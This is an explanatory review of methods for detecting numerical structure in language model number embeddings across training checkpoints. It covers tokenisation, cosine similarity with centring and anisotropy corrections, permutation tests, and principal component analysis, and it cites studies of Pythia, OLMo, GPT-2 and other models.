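# Detecting emerging numerical structure in language model representations during training

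## Number vectors, checkpoints and the kinds of structure to look for

A language model represents every number it processes as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand real values. Before training, these vectors are random. After training, they often show numerical structure, meaning a regular relation between the vectors and the values of the numbers. For example, the vector for "4" may lie between those for "3" and "5", or the vectors for even digits may lie on one side and those for odd digits on the other. Researchers look for such relations in checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in its training, to find out when they arise and whether they matter to how the model handles numbers. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what the quantities inside a neural network represent. Researchers use a few mostly old tools (similarity measures, principal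 component analysis, Fourier analysis and linear classifiers), and each can make vectors appear to have structure when they have none.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The vocabulary maps each token to an integer ID, and the ID picks out one row of a table of vectors (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). This table, the embedding matrix, has $V$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the model. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, put $V$ at around 50,000 to 100,000 for many models. Each token's row is its token embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs, so the "7" in "(7)" and the "7" in "7%" start from identical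 vectors.

Every occurrence of a number token starts with the same embedding, but the vectors diverge as the model processes different texts. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each vector through a stack of layers, which add information from the preceding tokens. The vector for a token inside or after a given layer is a hidden state, and it depends on the surrounding text. Because the same number token can have any number of hidden states, anyone who studies numbers in hidden states has to choose a sentence for them to appear in or average over many sentences.

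To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its last hidden state $h$ with each of a second set of $V$ vectors, the output embeddings. The result for token $v$, $h \cdot w_v$, is that token's score, or logit, where $w_v$ is its output embedding. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, call the matrix of output embeddings the readout. Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, which are then called tied. In an untied model the two matrices are separate, so the input and output vectors for "7" need not resemble each other. The Pythia models are untied because earlier work had suggested that this makes interpretability research easier (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models of about 300 million parameters with tied embeddings to study how number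 representations form.

The choice affects how a number vector moves during training. Papadimitriou and Prince point out that in an untied model, an input row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the current batch. Each prediction, however, pulls the output row of the correct next token towards the hidden state and pushes all other output rows away from it, so the output vector for "7" moves even on text that contains no numbers. A tied matrix receives both kinds of update, so a result about input embeddings in an untied model may not hold for a tied one.

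### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Each training step processes one batch of text and updates the weights once. The checkpoint at step 0, called the step-0 model, holds the random weights the model starts with. It is the natural baseline because any pattern a method finds there comes from chance or from the method itself.

Few developers publish checkpoints, and fewer publish early ones. Biderman and colleagues released 154 for each Pythia model: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step trains on 2,097,152 tokens, so checkpoints from step 1,000 onward are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. Papadimitriou and Prince used 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the largest model in the suite, and every third of the 558 checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI has released for OLMo-7B.

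Having many checkpoints helps little if they start late. He et al. found that the output embeddings of Pythia models reorganise most strongly between step 512 and about step 1,600, within roughly the first one per cent of training. They then compared the timing of checkpoints in other public suites. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000 of its first training stage, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. If number vectors organise as early as the output embeddings do, these suites show only the result.

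The original Pythia suite contains a single training run for each model size and dataset, and a different random seed might have produced a different arrangement of the digits. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine runs per size, with about 7,000 new checkpoints, so researchers can check whether a pattern recurs across runs.

### Which numbers have a vector of their own

Whether a number has its own token varies widely between tokenisers. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Without special rules for numbers, BPE splits them inconsistently. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) mapped the three-digit strings in GPT-3's vocabulary and found gaps with no clear structure. For example, 710 may have a token when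 711 does not. OLMo and Pythia also use BPE. Fu and colleagues counted single tokens for 819 of the integers from 0 to 999 in GPT-2, and for 877 in the non-transformer model Mamba-2.8B. These gaps cause problems for any method that assumes evenly spaced values.

Many newer tokenisers split text by a rule before merging starts. Merges never cross these splits, so the rule limits which tokens can form (*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026). The rule for OpenAI's GPT-4o splits digits from the left into runs of up to three, so "1234567" becomes "123", "456" and "7" (*Faster Superword Tokenization*, 2026). Llama-3's tokeniser has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, which has made it popular for research on number embeddings. But a rule that permits three-digit tokens does not guarantee that they form. One tokeniser in *TokEval* (2026)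 uses the GPT-4o rule, yet the only number tokens in its vocabulary are the ten single digits.

Other developers split every number into digits on purpose. Singh and Strouse list PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama in this group, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds the Qwen models. Such a model has only ten number embeddings, so it can represent 47 as a quantity only in its hidden states, typically in the state for the "7", the first point at which the model has processed both digits. Llama-3 can likewise represent 4,700 as a quantity only in its hidden states.

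A number also has different vectors depending on how it is written. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a digit can absorb the space before it, so "7", " 7" and "seven" are separate tokens with separate embeddings, which are unrelated at step 0. He and colleagues, for instance, tested Pythia on number comparisons whose answers are single tokens that include the leading space. Under the GPT-4o rule, the space isn't joined to the digit, so there is no " 7" token. In models that have both forms, the choice between them matters because the bare "7" also occurs as the last fragment of longer numbers that the tokeniser has split, while " 7" mostly stands for the number seven in running text or begins a longer number. Studies that pool the two forms, or don't report which one they used, are hard to compare.

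### Four arrangements

Numerical structure can take several forms, which differ in which vectors lie close together. The table sketches three of them, plus a weaker arrangement in the first row that separates numbers from words. Each row gives made-up positions along one direction in the embedding space.

| Arrangement | "1" | "2" | "3" | "8" | "9" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers apart from words | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
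| Even number line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | – |
| Compressed number line | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.95 | – |
| Odd/even classes | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – |

Number vectors can cluster in one region, apart from words, without any order among them. A model with this arrangement has only grouped a category of token, as it could group adjectives or place names. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports a finer grouping, in which models keep different number formats apart while the relations among the numbers stay similar across formats.

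On a number line, position along one direction rises with value. On an even line, equal differences in value give equal distances, so "1" and "2" are as far apart as "8" and "9". On a compressed line, the distances shrink as the numbers grow. The positions in the table are logarithms to base 10, so the gap between "1" and "2" is about six times the gap between "8" and "9", and 10 and 100 are as far apart as 1 and 10. Zero has no logarithm, so studies of compression must leave it out or shift every value by one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds this kind of compression. The logarithm of the value accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in the distances between number representations, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the number of digits. Over a range as short as 1 to 9, the two kinds of line are hard to tell apart because both put the digits in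 the same order and differ only in spacing.

Periodic structure ignores size. It groups numbers by their remainder after division, such as odd against even (remainder after division by 2) or the last digit (remainder after division by 10). One way to encode the last digit is a circle, with the number $n$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right).$$

On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 983 all fall on (−0.31, 0.95), 4 falls a tenth of a turn further on, and 8 lies opposite 3. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every trained language model they examined. Wave-like structure is common but may not be universal. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes it across a range of open models but reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates.

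Vectors with hundreds of dimensions can hold all of these structures at once, which makes distances harder to interpret. For example, a model might place $n$ at $0.5n$ along one direction and, along another, at +1 if $n$ is even and −1 if it is odd. The first direction is a perfect number line, but 3 is closer to 7, at a distance of 2.00, than to 4, at $\sqrt{0.5^2+2^2}\approx 2.06$, and its nearest neighbours are 1 and 5. Real models contain similar mixtures. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked language models how similar pairs of integers are. They could describe the answers by combining numerical distance on a logarithmic scale with edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. These two measures can disagree. 199 and 200 differ by only one in value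 but in all three characters, whereas 199 and 999 differ by 800 but in only one character. The models' internal vectors showed the same combination of the two measures.

### The ten digits as a running example

The simplest case is the ten digit tokens, "0" to "9", in a model such as Pythia-160M, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions. Each digit has one row in the model's input embedding matrix of 50,304 rows, so every checkpoint yields a table of ten rows and 768 columns. Digits are so common in text that practically every batch updates all ten rows. The ten vectors form 45 pairs, and one can compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which measures how closely the two vectors point the same way. After centring, which subtracts the average of the ten vectors from each of them, they vary in at most nine mutually perpendicular directions, however many dimensions the embedding has.

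The example's ten digits can show a number line, or a separation of odd from even with five digits in each class. They can't show whether the model groups numbers by last digit, because each group would have only one member. That test needs larger numbers, such as 13 and 23. *Gemma 3 270M's Digit Embeddings*, an informal analysis of a Google model, has the same limit. In its three-dimensional plot, zero is apart from the other nine digits, which form a rough circle in their natural order, with the number words roughly parallel to them. The circle fits a period of 10 and a bent number line equally well, and the post doesn't compare the result with shuffled labels or an untrained model.

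### Three separate questions

With ten digit vectors in 768 dimensions, there is always a direction that puts the digits in perfect order, unless the vectors are degenerate. Placing them at exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 means solving ten equations in 768 unknowns, which is practically always possible for random vectors. The step-0 model has such a direction too, so a plot showing the digits in order at step 3,000 is not enough to establish a pattern. The strength of the evidence depends on how the direction was found, how much of the variation lies along it, and how often the same search succeeds on random vectors or with the digits' labels shuffled.

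A pattern that passes this test may still reflect something other than numerical value. Token frequency is the obvious alternative explanation, since small numbers are more common in text than large ones. Fu and colleagues analyzed how often each number occurs in a training corpus, without using a model, and found peaks at the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 as in the embeddings.

Finding a pattern in number vectors does not show that the model uses it. He and colleagues distinguish between information that is available in a hidden state and information that the model expresses. Information is available if a linear probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose, can decode it. The model expresses it only if its own readout scores the correct answer higher. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" above "are", but multiplying the same hidden state with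 the fully trained model's output embeddings gives "are". The information needed to choose the right verb was therefore available before the model's own readout could use it. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode numerical order from number vectors even though no later layer uses it. Correct answers alone wouldn't show that the model uses this order, because it might reach them by another route. Showing use requires altering the structure and checking whether the answers change.

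## Comparing number vectors by cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Numerical structure of any kind in a checkpoint should make the cosine similarity between two number vectors depend on the values of the numbers.

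### The procedure

To compare the ten digit embeddings of Pythia-160M, one centres them, computes the cosine of every pair, and arranges the results in a 10-by-10 matrix with rows and columns in order from 0 to 9. The matrix is symmetric with ones on the diagonal, so the 45 entries above the diagonal determine the rest. Researchers usually plot it as a heat map. The colour scale should run from −1 to 1 at every checkpoint, because a scale stretched to fit the data makes slight differences among the cosines of random vectors look like a pattern.

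The next step is to correlate the 45 cosines with the numerical distance $|i-j|$. A negative correlation means that digits close in value tend to have similar vectors. The test for a compressed number line uses $|\log i-\log j|$ instead and drops zero, which leaves 36 pairs. For 1 to 9, the two distances correlate at 0.85, so a slightly better fit for one is weak evidence about the spacing. This comparison is a simple case of representational similarity analysis, which a later section applies across checkpoints.

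The 45 pairs are not independent, as an ordinary significance test assumes they are, because each digit belongs to nine of them and one unusual vector shifts nine cosines at once. Suppose that "0" is less similar to the other digits, as in the Gemma plot described earlier, and that those nine are all equally similar to one another. Pairs that include "0" differ by 5 on average and the rest by 3.3, so similarity correlates with numerical distance at −0.30. With 45 independent pairs this correlation would be significant (p ≈ 0.04), even though the vectors for 1 to 9 have no order.

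The Mantel test, named after the statistician Nathan Mantel, avoids this error by shuffling the labels of the digits instead of the pairs. Each shuffle hands the ten labels to the ten vectors at random, which reorders the rows and columns of the cosine matrix together and keeps the dependence between pairs intact. One then recomputes the correlation. If $b$ out of $B$ shuffles give a correlation at least as strong as the real one,

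$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

In the example, the odd vector gives the same correlation whether its label is "0" or "9", so about two shuffles in ten match the real result and p is about 0.2. A low p-value shows that similarity depends on which vector has which label, but the reason could be token frequency or another confound attached to the labels rather than numerical value.

### Why centring comes first

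Suppose that each of ten number vectors is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and a private vector of length 1, with the private vectors perpendicular to the common vector and to one another. The dot product of any two number vectors is $3^2+0=9$ and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9. This high value comes from the common vector and doesn't reflect numerical structure, since "3" is no closer to "4" than to "9".

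If the common part has length $m$, the cosine is $m^2/(m^2+1)$, which is 0 for $m=0$, 0.5 for $m=1$ and 0.9 for $m=3$. A common part that grows during training therefore raises every cosine in the heat map from one checkpoint to the next. A researcher tracking the average cosine among digits could mistake this for the model gradually learning to group digits together, when their private parts haven't changed and every other token may be gaining the same common part. The correlation between cosine and $|i-j|$ is safer because it doesn't change when all the cosines rise by the same amount.

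Centring removes the common part but shifts the baseline. Let $e_1,\dots,e_{10}$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $\bar e$ their average. Then

$$(e_i-\bar e)\cdot(e_j-\bar e)=-\tfrac{1}{10},\qquad \lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2=\tfrac{9}{10},\qquad \cos=-\tfrac19 .$$

After centring, ten unrelated digits have pairwise cosines of about −0.11, so slightly negative values don't show that the model represents the digits as opposites. For $n$ vectors the baseline is $-1/(n-1)$, which is negligible for a thousand numbers. The step-0 model is close to this unrelated case because random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosines scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$, and centring shifts them to around −0.11. If the ten centred vectors all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/9 however they are arranged, so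 only the differences between pairs carry information.

The choice of which average to subtract also matters. Subtracting the average of the whole vocabulary keeps what the numbers share with one another but not with words, so number tokens that cluster together without any internal order still have positive cosines with one another. If one subtracts the average of the numbers instead, this shared part is removed and only the differences among the numbers remain. Either way, one has to recompute the average at each checkpoint.

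### What each arrangement predicts

On a circle with period $T$, the number $i$ lies at the angle $2\pi i/T$. The dot product of two points on the unit circle is

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{T}\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{T}+\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{T}\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{T}=\cos\tfrac{2\pi\Delta}{T},\qquad \Delta=i-j,$$

so similarity depends only on the difference between the numbers and returns to 1 whenever that difference is a multiple of $T$. The heat map has stripes parallel to the diagonal. Centring changes nothing if the numbers cover whole periods, because the points then average to zero. If a model combines several circles, the cosine is a weighted average of such waves, with weights proportional to the squared radii, and the stripes remain.

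Cosine similarity gives a much cruder picture of a perfectly straight number line. After centring, every vector is a positive or negative multiple of one direction, so every cosine is +1 or −1. The digits 0 to 4 form one block and 5 to 9 another, and "0" is exactly as similar to "4" as to "1". A compressed line also gives two blocks, but the border between them may move. For 1 to 9 on a logarithmic scale, the border falls between 4 and 5. On an evenly spaced line over the same range, "5" is at the centre, so its vector is zero and its cosines are undefined.

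A straight line alone therefore can't produce a band of high similarity that fades smoothly away from the diagonal. That takes a curve or many dimensions. For example, such a band appears if each number's vector differs from the previous one by a step of equal length, perpendicular to all earlier steps. The table compares this arrangement with the others for the digits 0 to 9, after centring.

| Arrangement | "0" and "1" | "4" and "5" | "0" and "9" | Correlation with $\lvert i-j\rvert$ |
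|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated digits | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | undefined |
| Straight, even line | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |
| New direction at each step | 0.81 | 0.41 | −0.58 | −0.87 |
| Circle of period 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.52 |
| Odd/even classes | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.13 |

The perfect line scores lower than the staircase of new directions, and a circle still reaches −0.52 even though 9 is as close to 0 as 1 is. The correlation can show that some kind of order is present, but the matrix is needed to identify which kind. The corner entry for "0" and "9" distinguishes a circle from the other arrangements. Real vectors also contain noise, which makes the two blocks of a line less distinct. If the digits lie one unit apart on a line and each also has a private, perpendicular part of length 3, "0" and "1" have a cosine of 0.62 but "4" and "5" only −0.14, because the vectors near the middle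 are mostly noise. The matrix then has cosines far from zero in its corners and close to zero in its centre, unlike a band along the diagonal.

### Anisotropy

Vectors in trained language models rarely spread evenly in all directions, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors had no preferred direction. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.95 between two number vectors would be unusually high in a layer where random words average 0, but below average where they average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the similarities measured there. This corrects the level of the cosines but doesn't change their correlation with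 numerical distance, because it subtracts the same amount from every pair in a layer.

For token embeddings, much of the problem is a common shift away from the origin. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces this shift to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating the weights. At each prediction, the gradients for the correct token's output embedding and for all the others sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average embedding unchanged. Adam divides each token's update by the typical size of that token's recent gradients. This enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the average embedding drifts.

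The drift can be large. In tied models of 125 million parameters, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average embedding was 0.67 times as long as a typical embedding after 5 billion training tokens, 0.75 times after 10 billion and 0.82 times after 20 billion. If all embeddings had the same length, the average cosine between two tokens would be the square of this ratio, so it would rise from about 0.45 to 0.67 even if the model learned nothing about numbers. The three values come from separate training runs, not from checkpoints of one run. Models of 355 and 760 million parameters showed a similar rise, but models with more than a billion did not. At 1.3 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.45 after 26 billion tokens and 0.43 after 105 billion. When the researchers made Adam use the same scaling for all tokens, the ratio in the small models was at most 0.03.

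*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise attributes the shift to the output embeddings and cites evidence that embeddings are spread almost evenly around their own centre. In an untied model such as Pythia, the input embeddings should therefore be less affected. But the effect varies too much between models to assume it is small. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which centres all vectors before taking cosines, compares six recent models and reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

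### Oversized dimensions and rank-based similarity

Hidden states often need more than centring. The cosine is a sum in which coordinate $k$ contributes $u_kv_k/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, so a coordinate with very large values can outweigh all the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these contributions for four transformers and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" often dominated the sum. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

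A large but constant coordinate would do little harm, because centring removes it. The researchers therefore tested whether the oversized coordinates determine which pairs look similar. When they deleted a single coordinate in layer 11 of BERT and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's token embeddings, the new values explained 99.9 per cent. The problem is thus mainly in the later layers, and a heat map of digit embeddings is easier to trust than one of digit hidden states. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates barely changed the models' predictions, so the cosines there mostly measured something that had little effect on those predictions.

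Some of these coordinates respond to a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between the first tokens of different inputs was above 0.99. This is a problem when recording the hidden state of a number given alone, such as "7", but putting a few words before the number avoids it.

Timkey and van Schijndel judged several corrections by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Subtracting each coordinate's average helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still varied far more than the rest. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked best overall. They estimated the averages and standard deviations from a large sample of text. Ten digit vectors would be too few for this, and standardising on them would also inflate coordinates in which the digits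 barely differ.

Rank-based similarity needs no such estimates. Spearman's correlation replaces each vector's entries with their ranks, from smallest to largest, and correlates the two lists of ranks, so a value of 180 counts only as the highest rank. Papadimitriou and Prince used one minus this correlation as their distance throughout their study of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints. They got nearly identical results when they repeated their comparisons with human judgements of word similarity using cosine and Euclidean distance, which suggests that these results did not depend on oversized coordinates.

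*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) gives a rough rule for when the choice of similarity measure matters. Parupudi compared 19 measures on 19 models by how well they predicted the similarity of sentence pairs. Where the variance was spread over many coordinates, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. Where a single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance, the rank-based measure improved the correlation with the correct labels by 0.053 on average. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41 per cent of the variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. Deleting the ten directions with the most variance removed 87 per cent of the best alternative's advantage over cosine, compared with 10 per cent for ten random directions. Parupudi tested sentences, so the exact threshold may not carry over to numbers,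 but the share of variance in the largest coordinate takes little compute to measure at every checkpoint.

Deleting the top directions is a riskier correction for number vectors, because a number line could lie along one of them. Parupudi found that deleting them made cosine slightly worse in the models with well-spread variance. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) also reviews evidence that dominant directions can hold real structure, such as syntax.

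Comparing vectors by the ranks of their coordinates also has weaknesses. Vectors that share a large component have similar rankings, so they still need to be centred first. The rankings also depend on the coordinate axes, whereas rotating the whole space doesn't change any cosine. Agreement between the two measures is therefore more informative than either result alone. A band that appears with cosine but not with ranks probably comes from a few coordinates.

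Even a cosine free of these problems may not reflect anything the model computes. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models whose predictions are dot products between two sets of learned vectors. Under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate by any factor in the first set and dividing it by the same factor in the second leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines within each set. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but halving the second coordinate gives them a cosine of 0.6. In one case, some choice of factors makes the cosine of every pair of different items exactly 0. Under another objective, which penalises the size of each set separately, the cosines are unique.

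Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, but they expect similar trouble in deep ones. The output embeddings of an untied transformer can be rescaled in a comparable way. The last normalisation step multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned factor, and doubling that factor while halving the same coordinate of every output embedding leaves the logits unchanged. The cosine between the output vectors for "3" and "4" therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide the scale between the learned factors and the embeddings.

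### Distance, size and ratio effects

Psychologists have long measured how quickly people decide which of two numbers is larger. People are faster when the numbers are far apart (the distance effect) and, at a fixed distance, when the numbers are small, so they compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9 (the size effect). They are also faster when the ratio of the larger number to the smaller is higher (the ratio effect). These effects suggest a compressed mental number line. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (February 2026) looks for these effects in language models, treating high cosine similarity between two number vectors as the counterpart of a slow response.

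The researchers tested the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits and as words, in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics. They wrote five sentences for each of several tasks, such as quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, arithmetic and order ("The number after two is three"), and recorded the number's hidden state about three quarters of the way through the layers. For each task they made three fits: a straight line to similarity against the distance $|i-j|$ between two numbers, a straight line to normalised similarity against the smaller number, and a decaying exponential to similarity against the ratio of the larger number to the smaller. They left out the tasks about odd and prime numbers, whose vectors had a different structure.

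They describe the distance and ratio fits as near-perfect in both BERT and the mathematical Qwen model. The size effect was stable across tasks in BERT. In Qwen, it appeared for "greater than" comparisons and successors but not for "smaller than" comparisons and predecessors. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) applied the same approach to ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and found that the distance and ratio effects emerged over training.

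These results make it plausible that similarity falls with numerical distance, but the distance and ratio effects are not independent findings. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.843 between the difference of two numbers and the ratio of the smaller to the larger over all 36 pairs from 1 to 9. A model that shows one effect will therefore almost inevitably show something like the other.

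The evidence for compression is weaker still, because the study scales the vectors to unit length but does not report centring them before taking cosines. Without centring, even an evenly spaced line can produce a size effect. If each number $n$ is at the point $(n,5)$, where 5 is a component shared by all the numbers, consecutive numbers are always 1 apart, but the angle between them, measured from the origin, shrinks as $n$ grows. The cosine is 0.983 for 1 and 2 and 0.999 for 8 and 9, so the larger pair looks more similar, as it would on a compressed line. Frequency could also make small numbers look less similar than large ones. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words in BERT, and small numbers are more frequent than large ones.

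The test sentences could also produce the distance effect. In "The number after two is three", the model processes "two" before "three", so the hidden state for "three" may contain information about "two". Neighbouring numbers would then have similar vectors because they occur in each other's sentences. The quantity sentences avoid this problem because they contain no second number. The study also reports neither a comparison with an untrained model nor a label-shuffling test for the three effects, so it is unclear how strong a fit the same nine tokens and sentences would give without any learned order.

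The paper does shuffle labels in a separate analysis. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and rescales one set of vectors to lie as closely as possible on another, then measures the remaining mismatch. Between sets of number vectors from different tasks, the average mismatch was about 0.010, against 0.077 to 0.273 after shuffling the numbers' identities. This gap is good evidence that the tasks share an arrangement in which each number's identity matters. The low mismatch alone would be weak evidence, because nine random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so a rotation can lay one such set almost exactly on another, whichever number goes with which. For the same reason, shuffling random vectors would make hardly any difference. But an arrangement by frequency or by similarity of context would produce the same gap, because the analysis only compares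 model vectors with each other and never uses the numbers' values.

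## Finding an ordered axis with principal component analysis

A straight number line produces only two blocks in a cosine heat map, because cosines discard how far each number lies along the line. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps those positions. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the principal components. If the number vectors differ mostly by value, the first component is a number line. But PCA doesn't use the numbers' values, so no component is guaranteed to follow them.

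### The procedure

The starting point is a matrix $X$ with one row for each of the $n$ number vectors and one column for each of their $d$ dimensions, such as the 10-by-768 table for the digits of Pythia-160M. One centres the rows, then takes the singular value decomposition of the result:

$$\tilde X=U\Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of $V$ are the principal components, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how widely the vectors spread along each component. The score of number $i$ on component $k$ is its position along that component, and the explained variance is the component's share of the total:

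$$t_{ik}=\tilde x_i\cdot v_k=\sigma_k u_{ik},\qquad \text{explained variance}_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The last step is to correlate the scores on each component with the numbers' values and, excluding zero, with their logarithms. A rank correlation tests whether the numbers are in order, regardless of their spacing. Values and their logarithms correlate at 0.95 for 1 to 9 but at 0.87 for 1 to 999, so the longer range makes it easier to distinguish even spacing from logarithmic spacing.

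Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, point out that the sign of a component is arbitrary. The digits may run left to right at one checkpoint and right to left at the next even though the embeddings have not changed, so only the absolute value of the correlation matters. They also warn that some software standardises every column by default. This suits measurements in different units, but all the coordinates of an embedding share one scale.

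Ten digits give at most nine components, because the centred vectors sum to zero, so any nine determine the tenth. In general, $n$ numbers in $d$ dimensions give at most $n-1$ or $d$ components, whichever is smaller. The average variance explained per component is therefore at least 11 per cent for ten digits, but can be as low as 0.13 per cent for a thousand numbers in 768 dimensions. A first component with 15 per cent of the variance would be unremarkable in the first case and very large in the second. Random vectors can also produce an ordered component, especially among the smaller components, and a later section calculates how often this happens.

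### How the choice of tokens changes the first component

PCA describes the differences within one set of vectors, so adding or removing tokens can change every component. In a set that mixes numbers with words, the largest difference is often between the two groups, so the first component separates them and any number line appears in a later component.

A set of only numbers can have the same problem. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) applied PCA to the hidden states after the first layer of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For the numbers 0 to 99, the scores on the first component rose roughly in a straight line. For 0 to 360, the scores jumped sharply at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark took as a sign that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

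A jump like this can look like a number line if one checks only the correlation. For example, if the first component gave every number below 100 one score and every number from 100 to 360 another, the scores would correlate with value at 0.78 despite having no order within either group. Plotting the scores and computing the correlation separately for numbers with the same number of digits avoids this mistake.

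The first component tracks numerical value even less closely when PCA is run on ordinary text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined 65,535 hidden states from layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and reports a correlation above 0.999 between a vector's absolute score on the first component and its length. The absolute score also had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with token frequency. A researcher who projected the digits onto this component could therefore find them in order simply because small numbers are more common than large ones.

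### Number order in ALBERT and Gemma

Wennberg and Henter (2024) made early use of PCA on number embeddings in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*. They studied ALBERT, a family of language models in four sizes, each with an earlier version and one trained for longer. For each of the eight models, they ran a separate PCA on the token embeddings of each of several sets of numerical words and symbols, then plotted one or two leading components.

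The first set contained 42 vectors, for the numbers 0 to 20 written as digits and as words. In the plane of the first two components, digits and words each formed an elongated cluster, and values mostly increased in the same direction in both. Zero and twenty were out of place, and numbers above ten lay closer together. The integers from 0 to 100 formed a rough horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together and round numbers nearer the middle. A horseshoe is weaker evidence of a number line than it looks, because PCA produces arches from many kinds of smoothly varying data, as a later section explains.

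Wennberg and Henter plotted the other two sets along the first component alone. The words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were in the correct order in all eight models. The ordinals "first" to "seventh" were also in order, but "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" were close together and often out of order.

Chance is unlikely to explain the order of the five magnitude words. They can be arranged in 120 orders, of which two are correct (one for each sign of the component), so random scores would produce a correct order once in 60 attempts. Even if only the four model sizes count as independent, the probability of a correct order in all four is about one in 13 million. Token frequency is harder to rule out, because models that learn from similar text would repeat the same frequency pattern. Wennberg and Henter suggest that frequency may explain the crowding of large numbers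 and the odd position of round ones. They report neither explained variance nor a frequency control.

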